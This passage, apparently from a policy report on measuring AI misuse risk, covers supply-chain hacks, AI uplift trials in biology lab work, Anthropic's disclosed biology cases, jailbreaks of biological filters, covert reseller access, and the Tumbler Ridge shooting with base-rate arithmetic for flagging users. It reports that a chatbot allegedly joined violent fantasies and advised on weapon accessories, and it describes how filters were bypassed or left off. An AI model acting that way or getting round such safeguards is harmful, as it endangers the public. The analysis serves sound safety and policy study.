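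Counting incidents is also a poor way to judge break-ins at suppliers, because one breach can affect many organisations. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group, breached one online software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In a similar attack, a hacker reached thousands of organisations through one supplier. A simple count would record each attack as a single breach. NotPetya also entered through one supplier, but its makers wanted to destroy data, whereas ShinyHunters wanted to sell it. The same access would have allowed either, so these breaches show how many organisations an attacker could reach, but not whether anyone intends to cause damage like NotPetya's.

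Petty criminals are most informative about how soon attacks follow the disclosure of a flaw. When a software company publishes a repair, it also draws attention to the flaw, and attackers race to exploit the flaw before everybody has updated. Suppose that owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers every 30 days. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's repair, when about 26% of computers would still have been vulnerable. After five days, 89% would have been vulnerable, about 3.5 times as many.

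If AI lets attackers produce working attacks sooner, it helps saboteurs as much as thieves. Thieves are numerous and can't hide their activity for long, so the speed at which they exploit new flaws gives an estimate of the minimum speed at which a state could do so. The number of thefts is much less useful for judging the risk of sabotage. If thefts fell by half in a year but came days instead of months after a flaw was disclosed, the danger of another NotPetya would have grown.

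This measure doesn't cover a flaw that only one government knows about. Governments would also need a different approach to encryption, because the small events that precede a disaster there may look harmless. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. A thief who copies a file he can't open does no visible damage, and his victim may see no reason to report it. If he later learns to break the encryption, changing to a new standard won't protect the copy he already has.

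Companies and governments could begin collecting most of these figures now, but none of the figures has a record of successful forecasts yet. The lower tiers of the API's refinery standard still lack one too. Guru and colleagues are discussing with MITRE how to add categories for AI-run attacks to ATT&CK, which would at least let different companies count the same thing. The share of systems still on older encryption is useful even without a forecasting record, because each system that moves to the new standards is out of reach of the weaknesses the two companies found, whether or not anyone else has found them.

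## Biological misuse and what comes before it

Unlike a severe hack, a biological attack that kills thousands doesn't begin with the methods of petty criminals. Researchers therefore have to judge the danger by looking at what an attacker would need and whether AI makes it easier to get.

### Five conditions that must hold together

A mass-casualty biological attack requires a person or group that intends to kill many people and can do skilled laboratory work, obtain the materials, produce enough of a dangerous agent, and release it so that it reaches many victims. If any of these is missing, the attack fails or never starts.

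The chance of an attack is therefore the product of several chances. Suppose 1,000 people seriously intend such an attack in a given year. The table shows how their chances might change as AI improves. Each chance applies to someone who has already met the conditions above it, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Condition | No help from AI | AI helps with skilled work | AI also helps with production |
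|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled work | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Materials | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Production | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 |
| Release | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| All four | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Nobody knows the real numbers, and several of these could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the bottom row is not a forecast. But changing any one condition changes the result by the same factor. If AI makes people five times as likely to succeed at the skilled work, attacks become five times as likely, even though almost everyone who tries still fails.

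If the number of AI scams doubles, nothing in the table changes, because spam and ordinary fraud pass through none of the five conditions.

The multiplication also affects who is most likely to succeed. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled attackers who vary in power and must succeed at every step in a chain. They found that a biological attack is likely to come from a powerful actor, although weak actors are far more numerous. Suppose a well-equipped team has a 50% chance of success at each step and a lone amateur has 5%. Over five steps the team is 100,000 times as likely to succeed as the amateur, so it is the greater danger even if there are 10,000 amateurs for every team. If technology removes two of the steps, the team is only 1,000 times as likely to succeed, and the 10,000 amateurs together are ten times as dangerous as the team.

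Nelson and Rebecca Hersman have since argued that AI companies focus too much on lone attackers. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes their warning that this leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Whether lone amateurs deserve so much attention depends largely on how far AI can replace training and experience, which researchers have begun to measure.

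### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Researchers call the improvement a person gets from access to AI "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies a positive effect. To find out whether AI helps, researchers compare people who have AI with similar people who have only the internet.

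The largest public trial of laboratory work ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. For eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. The virus they tried to make was harmless.

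Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. AI users also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

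So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on them. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they didn't help at all.

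The result surprised many experts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users became less convinced over the eight weeks that AI was helping them.

AI helps much more with work at a computer. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. The models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as well as they could have. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of such studies, concludes that AI may help far more with digital analysis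 than with physical work.

Planning an attack falls somewhere in between. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Even so, all of them made critical errors. Smaller trials can be almost impossible to interpret. In a trial from Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten people used the AI company's new model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to write a plan in five hours. The Kimi group's average score was 6.6 and the Beam group's was 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, so three people produced the whole difference. The trial also had no internet-only group, so it can't show whether either model helped.

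### Why the novices failed

Many biosecurity experts attribute results like Hong and colleagues' to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If they are right, a better chatbot would change little. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause in the trial's conversations and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original records suggested that 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had chosen correctly, but only 12 went on to succeed, so the problem seemed to be poor laboratory technique.

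The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method. Of those 29, 12 succeeded (41%), about twice the 21% that the original records implied. The higher figure may overstate the novices' ability, since people who chose well may also have been better at the practical work, and Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper limit. They also found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore find a larger effect.

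Experts also disagree about how hard tacit knowledge is to acquire. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes basic laboratory skills, which take weeks or months to learn, from the expert judgement needed to diagnose a new problem, which takes years. It argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) similarly warns that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. Its evidence includes a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, though success with explosives is limited evidence about work with living things.

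*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* takes the opposite view, that policymakers overrate written knowledge and underrate the difficulty of combining every stage of a weapons project. Someone who can do each task separately may still fail to combine them, and none of these trials tests the whole process, which is a reason for caution about all of them.

Automation may eventually make the argument less important. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory in which AI agents plan experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still configured the machines, prepared the supplies and fixed breakdowns, and that the demonstrations didn't involve living cells. The system doesn't show that novices could do dangerous work, but similar laboratories could reduce the skill a user needs.

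### Why a trial is more informative than a count

A trial like Hong and colleagues' directly estimates one of the numbers in the chain. Because chance decides who gets AI, a difference between the groups too large to be luck must come from the AI. If the pooled estimate of 1.4 applied to all the skilled work, the illustrative rate of 0.01 attacks a year would rise to 0.014, with a plausible range of 0.007 to 0.026. A count of scams or banned accounts provides no such estimate for any of the five conditions. Developers can also run a trial before they release a model, when there is no misuse to count.

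Estimating risk from a trial result still takes judgement. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the trial. The forecasters associated a fivefold uplift with about twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That would make sense if novices accounted for about a quarter of the risk, since 0.75 + (0.25 × 5) = 2. The rest would come from people who already have the skills, and a trial on novices provides little evidence about them.

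Trials are also too expensive to repeat for every new model. The one Hong and colleagues ran cost $1.9 million, according to METR. Written tests are much cheaper, but Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many of the questions no longer distinguish one model from another. Models have also become more capable since 2025. Anthropic treats its Mythos 5 model as able to help people make known weapons, and thinks that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers.

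### Anthropic's five cases

Laboratory trials can't show who is trying to use AI for dangerous biology. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of people using Claude for work that could support biological weapons, and said it knew of no company that had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The company withheld their names, institutions and countries because it doesn't claim they meant harm.

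| The work | What Claude's biological filter did | What remained ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | Blocked every exchange about the application | The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute |
| Planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models | The results could help detect a natural pandemic strain early, or help someone create one |
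| A grant application on how relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system | Let it through, and Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour | The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help preserve or strengthen it |
| A catalogue of venoms, with software to redesign them | Mostly let it through | The stated aim was new medicines, but the software could also design paralysing agents |
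| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Mostly let it through | The researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the toxins vague in progress reports |

Anthropic says the filter worked as designed in the last two cases, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds. Even where the filter blocked requests, the research continued. Claude later helped edit papers from the mosquito-borne virus project, which described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function.

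The users' motives are hard to judge, even from thousands of messages. Anthropic compares the users to the scientists of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. In a programme like that, the user may be innocent, while the officials who intend harm never use the model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, quotes the computer scientist John Thickstun, who is uneasy that AI companies make such judgements "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

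The five cases can't provide a rate because Anthropic chose them for being notable, as it did its fraud and hacking cases. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search is closer to a systematic count, but it covers only users the company could link to those institutions. Kaelber (2026) observes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the disclosure added to the debate over whether to slow AI progress, but Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that an attack using Claude is imminent.

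Unlike ordinary scammers, who clearly intend harm but have no way to cause a mass-casualty attack, these scientists have training, laboratories and often dangerous samples, and nobody outside knows whether any of them intend harm. If a state did decide to use their work, that decision would come from a separate process that scam counts don't help to predict.

Some of them, like the dating-app studio, reached the model through resellers. The smallpox-related application came through a reseller that served more than a dozen customers, and its operator used some of the same internet relays as a banned network of fake accounts. Companies that investigate fraudulent accounts may therefore come across dangerous research.

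### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Two attacks before the age of AI show what warning there was when someone met most of the conditions. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, tried several times in the early 1990s to spread biological agents, but is not known to have killed anyone that way. In the summer of 1993, people living near one of its buildings in Tokyo complained of a foul smell. Officials sampled fluid from outside the building, but scientists identified the biological agent in it only years later.

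The cult had more success with chemicals. In June 1994 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a land dispute involving the cult. Seven people died and hundreds were hurt. Police at first suspected a local man who had reported the attack and whose wife was among the victims. By the start of 1995, a newspaper had reported traces linked to sarin near one of the cult's main sites. On 20 March 1995, two days before police planned to raid the cult, its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

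Matsumoto was a warning, since the same group used the same weapon nine months later. But it was a mass poisoning, already near the top of any severity pyramid. The failed biological releases were closer to minor events and would have warned equally well of the cult's intentions if anyone had recognised them. Even then, they would not have shown which weapon to expect, because the later deadly attack was chemical.

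In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic expects that attackers would probably have to build up to a catastrophic chemical attack through many smaller ones, giving the authorities chances to stop them, while a biological attack might come with no early warning. Aum fits this pattern, because its sarin left victims and chemical traces while its biological attempts left only a bad smell. But Aum is a single case, and the police did not prevent its next attack despite nine months of warning after Matsumoto.

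In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

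If the FBI was right, the lack of small attempts beforehand is easy to explain. Ivins already had the skill, the materials and a laboratory, so he had no need to practise on lesser targets or buy anything suspicious, and only his intent had to change. Investigators later pointed to personal signs, such as unusual late nights alone in the laboratory and emails about his own paranoid thoughts.

In the three years before the attack, Americans received hundreds of letters that falsely claimed to contain anthrax. These minor incidents looked related to the attack, but they met none of the conditions except, in a crude way, release, because a hoaxer needs only an envelope and some powder. An analyst who extrapolated from them would have been studying people who wanted to frighten others and had no anthrax. Catching every hoaxer would not have reduced the risk from Ivins. The hoaxes may even have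 made the real letters harder to recognise.

### What blocked requests reveal

A defender of counting could still argue that companies should track blocked biological requests, including crude ones. These requests are some of the only data on how many people want this kind of help, and intent is the least understood of the five conditions. They also test the safeguards that a serious attacker would face. If clumsy users start getting past those safeguards, a capable attacker could too.

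Anthropic's cases provide some support. A single blocked request for help with a grant application led the company to the platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. But investigators found the platform because they read the request, noticed the military institute and followed up, and the total number of blocked requests that month would not have led them to it.

The total is a poor measure of demand. It includes students, novelists, people testing the filter and legitimate researchers whose questions sound alarming, and it changes whenever the company adjusts the filter or a news story makes people curious. It can also fall while demand rises, as when the platform sent its sensitive requests to a competitor's model instead. In the cases involving smallpox relatives, venoms and toxins, the filter mostly let the work through, so the total would hardly have included those users.

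The argument about safeguards is better, because petty rule-breaking and catastrophic misuse share a cause when both exploit the same weakness. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or disguising a request so that a model answers when it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on almost any request. Somebody who finds one for fun and posts it online weakens a barrier for everyone, including would-be mass murderers. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak against its biological filter, and more than 100 people take part each month.

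This applies only to attempts to get past that filter, which scammers have no need to do. Even those attempts are hard to turn into a useful statistic. Anthropic has given less priority to searching past conversations for jailbreaks because it didn't find the results actionable enough. Companies would do better to fix each bypass quickly than to track how often bypasses occur.

### Biological events worth counting

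The five conditions suggest which small events to record. Each of these events is rare or hard to see, so a change in the number recorded from one year to the next will usually mean little. The records are mainly useful for showing where a barrier has failed.

- **Safeguards that were not working.** The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's biological filters did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Like the faulty gauge at Texas City, this was a failure worth recording whether or not anyone exploited it, and no count of banned accounts would have revealed it.
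- **Jailbreaks that stay open.** The number of days between the discovery of a universal jailbreak and its repair measures how long an attacker could have used it. It leaves out jailbreaks that their discoverers keep secret.
- **Changes in what novices can do.** Repeating the same laboratory trial with newer models would show whether skill is becoming less of an obstacle, even if researchers can afford it only every year or two.
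- **Suspicious orders and missing materials.** Companies that make DNA to order can record the dangerous orders that their screening stops, and governments can place test orders to see how many get through. Laboratories can report missing samples. A scientist with authorised access, like Ivins, might not appear in any of these records.
- **Covert access by military or state-linked laboratories.** The time they take to return after a ban, which is also worth recording for fraudsters, would show how well account checks work against well-resourced users. It would not show what they intend.
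- **Failed releases and unusual outbreaks.** Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* lists outbreak surveillance, along with AI models and DNA screening, among the points where governments and companies could reduce the danger. Surveillance usually detects an attack only after people fall ill, so it is most useful as a warning if the first attempt fails or infects only a few.

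Officials might have exposed Aum Shinrikyo almost two years before the subway attack if they had promptly tested the one sample they took in 1993. Counting complaints about foul smells would not have exposed the group, because such complaints are common in any large city.

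## Whether one person's minor misuse warns of an attack

A count of minor misuse combines the acts of thousands of unrelated people. Investigators can instead identify the person behind a single act and watch for signs of something worse. In June 2025 OpenAI had the chance to do this with a ChatGPT user in Canada who later killed eight people.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI's automated systems flagged the user's account after she described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Staff reviewed the conversations and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The company banned the account for "furtherance of violent activities" but did not contact the police. AP (2026) reports that OpenAI's threshold for doing so was an imminent and credible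 risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the company saw no credible or imminent planning.

On 10 February 2026 the same person, then 18, killed two relatives at home and six people, five of them children, at a school in Tumbler Ridge, a British Columbia town of 2,700. She then killed herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

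The ban had not stopped her from using ChatGPT. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company found a second account only after the attacker's name became public. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) reports that OpenAI's customer service has encouraged banned users to open new accounts. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, describes a Mother Jones investigation alleging that in the months before the shooting the chatbot joined in violent fantasies and gave advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories. If that is right, she had moved from imagining violence to asking practical questions about a weapon, which is a more specific warning than violent scenarios alone.

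People disagree about how strong the warning was in June 2025. Lawsuits by survivors and victims' families allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended calling the RCMP, but that the company's public relations officials overruled them. OpenAI denies this. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who called the claim that the head of global affairs took part "absolutely false". If the lawsuits are right, investigators recognized the warning and managers ignored it, as managers did at Texas City. In OpenAI's version, its staff saw a disturbing account that did not look much like a plan.

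### OpenAI's new rules and the government's response

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

By then the company had loosened its criteria. O'Leary explains in the letter that a user may pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date, and that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the account it had banned. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags an account, a trained reviewer reads the conversation in context, and the most worrying cases are investigated further and may be referred to the police. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200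 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that it gave no earlier figure for comparison. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027.

The federal government was not satisfied with OpenAI's first response. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year. The results would help to judge the new rules, because OpenAI already knew what the user had gone on to do when it said that it would now refer the account. Referring every account that looked as alarming that year would have taken little work if there were ten others, but the police could not have investigated 50,000.

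British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A call might have prevented it, but eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and the police already knew the attacker from earlier mental-health contacts. Outsiders can't easily judge what officers would have made of the conversations. The province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share them, and *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company is contesting an order from the provincial privacy commissioner to produce documents.

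Canada's Parliament is also considering an online safety bill, C-34. The text published by Parliament would require a chatbot to break off a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would have to tell a new regulator what criteria they use for notifying the police, "if any", and how many times they did so. The bill doesn't require them to notify anyone, although GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* notes that the regulator could issue guidance on when they should. The bill also doesn't require companies to report the outcome of each referral, so the regulator might know that a company made 800 referrals a year without knowing how many concerned a real plot. Regulations could add this requirement later. The committee studying the bill had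 almost finished hearing witnesses by 5 December and will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

### What attackers do beforehand

Researchers who study attackers usually begin with known attacks and work backwards. Brent Smith, Kelly Damphousse and Paxton Roberts (2006), in *Pre-Incident Indicators of Terrorist Incidents*, used records of American terrorism cases to trace what the attackers had done earlier. Many had committed preparatory crimes, such as stealing weapons, making bombs or robbing people to raise money, and almost half lived within 30 miles of their targets. Stealing dynamite, unlike stealing sweets, supplies something that a bombing needs.

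*Building on Clues* (Strom et al., 2010) examined 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, of which the authorities foiled 68. In more than 80% of the foiled plots, the first clue came from the police or the public. Some clues were ordinary crimes. In 2005, police in Torrance, California, arrested two men for robbing filling stations, searched an apartment, and found that the robberies were paying for planned attacks on military and Jewish sites. The number of filling-station robberies in California that year would not have revealed the plot.

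Attackers also often tell someone beforehand. *Bombing Alone* (Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, 2014) covers 119 terrorists who mostly acted alone. In 64% of cases, the attacker had told family or friends what they intended to do. The US Secret Service and Department of Education (2002) studied 37 American school attacks and found that in 81% of them at least one other person knew what the attacker was considering. Only 17% of the attackers had threatened their targets directly, and fewer than a third were known to have been violent before. A search for earlier violence would therefore have missed most of these school attackers, but talking to their friends might have identified most of them.

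Some people now confide in chatbots. Threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones (2026) about confidential cases in which troubled people had discussed violence with one, and evidence emerged that the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University had used ChatGPT extensively. A friend who hears about a plan can judge whether it's out of character and can tell a parent. If someone tells only a chatbot, the company that runs it may be the only one that ever finds out, and its reviewers have only the text to judge by.

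### The error of reversing a probability

All of these studies measure how often attackers show warning signs. Someone who notices a sign needs to know how often people who show it go on to attack. The two figures can be very different, just as nearly all professional basketball players are tall but very few tall people play professional basketball.

Warning signs are common among people who never hurt anyone. Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets found in *Homicidal Fantasies* (1993) that about two-thirds of the American students they surveyed had imagined killing someone. Even if every future murderer had done the same, a person who had imagined it would be only about 1.5 times as likely as average to become one. The FBI logged about 108,000 possible terrorist threats and suspicious incidents between 2004 and 2007, and the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the overwhelming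 majority had no connection with terrorism.

The arithmetic is worse for a chatbot with a huge number of users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. Suppose a company has 1 billion users, 100 of whom will carry out an attack in the next year. Its detector is very good by the standards of such tools. It catches 80% of the future attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

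- It flags 80 of the 100 future attackers.
- It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,999,900 users, which is about 1 million people.
- Only 80 of roughly 1,000,080 flags are right, or 1 in about 12,500.

The detector flags four out of five attackers, but a flagged user has only a 0.008% chance of being an attacker because attackers are rare. Their base rate, meaning their share of all users before any warning sign is considered, is 1 in 10 million.

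A looser rule catches more attackers but wrongly flags many more users. If the company lowers its threshold so that it catches 90 of the 100 attackers but wrongly flags 0.3% of other users, false flags rise from 1 million to 3 million, or 200,000 more for each extra attacker caught. OpenAI's change after Tumbler Ridge involves this kind of trade-off, although nobody outside the company knows the real numbers.

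### How a second sign changes the odds

A flag is still useful, because it raises the odds that a particular user is an attacker from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 12,500. Investigators can then look for a second sign in a much smaller group. The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the sign is among attackers than among others. For independent signs the ratios multiply:

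odds after the signs = odds before × first ratio × second ratio

The detector has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.001, or 800. Suppose the second sign is that a relative has told the police they fear violence. If this is true of half of future attackers and 1% of other people, its ratio is 50. A third sign, such as a recent attempt to get a gun illegally, might also have a ratio of 50.

| Who remains | Future attackers | Other people | Chance that one of them is an attacker |
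|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the detector | 80 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 12,500 |
| Also show the second sign | 40 | 10,000 | 1 in 250 |
| Also show the third sign | 20 | 100 | 1 in 6 |

Requiring three signs narrows the search enough for a police force to manage, but it misses 80 of the 100 attackers. In general, requiring more evidence before acting means missing more attackers.

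The calculation depends on the signs being independent: an innocent person who shows the first must be no more likely than other innocent people to show the second. This is often untrue. A lonely teenager who writes violent stories with a chatbot may also worry his parents. If 20% of the wrongly flagged people show the second sign instead of 1%, 200,000 of them remain and the chance falls to 1 in 5,000. A second piece of software that reads the same conversation adds even less, because the same dark joke can set off both. The best second signs come from outside the conversation, such as from a relative or a gun shop.

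According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a summary of reporting by USA Today, OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had written to ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. The local police visited her and found that she had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him. They arrested him in May 2026, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including stalking, and received eight years' probation. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but the messages she had saved supported OpenAI's report.

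The Tumbler Ridge attacker's earlier mental-health contacts with the police might have been a second warning sign, but a weak one, because many people have such contacts and never harm anyone. The contacts might have been most useful because officers already knew where to go and whom to ask.

### Why one person's path can be more informative than a count

The number of referrals, like the number of banned accounts, depends partly on how many users a company has and how hard it looks for misuse. Each referral can still prevent an attack, depending on what the police find when they investigate that person. This doesn't require a stable ratio between violent conversations and shootings, as long as the sign that prompts a referral is more common among attackers than among other people and the police have a way to check whether the person is a threat.

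An investigator who follows one person can also use the order of events. Wishing a classmate dead, asking which guns are easiest to hide and trying to buy one would count as three minor incidents in a yearly total, but they look like preparation if one person does all three in a month. These incidents have a common cause in the person behind them, while a romance scam and a bioweapon lack one. Steps towards a particular attack are also different from a general tendency of offenders to escalate, for which the evidence from criminology is mixed.

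### What it costs

If people reviewed a million flags, strangers would read the private conversations of a million people who will never attack anyone. At ten minutes per flag, the review would take about 167,000 hours, a year's work for more than 80 people. A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford that, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material.

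A wrongful report to the police does more harm than a wrongful ban. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone in a mental-health crisis, who may never learn which sentence led to the visit. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article, objects that the Canadian bill gives no framework for deciding which crisis service suits which situation, and that "crisis service" might even include the RCMP. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill affects. Users also can't easily tell what would get them reported. According to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks without having published a threshold for either.

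Reporting also changes what people write. Someone planning an attack can switch to an openly available model on their own computer, where no company sees the conversation. People who are frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop talking about them, including to a chatbot that would have directed them to help. The Secret Service study depended on attackers talking to friends who didn't seem likely to report them, and people may tell much less to a chatbot they know is monitored.

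Companies can reduce some of this harm by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Refusing to discuss weapons in detail does little to hurt the 12,499 people who meant nothing by it when the odds are 1 in 12,500, and a police visit is easy to defend when they are 1 in 6. OpenAI is moving partly in this direction. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will share less information that could be misused when a user's recent conversations show warning signs, and that the company is working on extending those limits to anyone it thinks is under 18.

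### Whether this extends to biological and cyber attacks

The base rate is much lower for a biological catastrophe. If one user in a billion is planning one, the same detector would still raise a million false flags, and each flag would have about a 1 in 1.25 million chance of being right.

The possible harm is also much larger, which can justify following up weaker evidence. If each future attacker in the earlier example would kill eight people, each flag represents 8 / 12,500, or about 0.0006, expected deaths. If the biological attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding and would then kill a million people, each flag represents about 0.008 expected deaths, roughly 12 times as many. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company might reasonably check the credentials of thousands of innocent people who ask about dangerous viruses.

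Finding a good second sign is harder. A laboratory, training and orders for biological materials might distinguish a bioweapon maker from a teenager with violent fantasies, but not from a vaccine researcher, who has all three. Anthropic read thousands of messages from working scientists and still couldn't tell what they intended. A school attacker may boast to classmates, but people planning a biological attack are less likely to reveal their intent. A state programme trains its staff to keep secrets, and a lone insider may not need anyone's help. A group that fails several times first, as Aum Shinrikyo did, gives investigators more to follow if someone recognises the failed attempts.

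This approach suits severe cyberattacks better, because intruders often work for weeks and leave traces at each step. But many of the signs are weak. Guru and colleagues found certain hacking techniques to be three to five times as common among Anthropic's highest-risk users. Those techniques have likelihood ratios far below the detector's 800, so they help only within a group already under suspicion. The attackers may also be abroad, using false names and working for a government that won't arrest them, so calling the police may achieve little.

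Defenders can still act on the warning by protecting the target. After the June break-in, for example, Binance could have watched every computer on its wallet team more closely, even without knowing who the hackers were.
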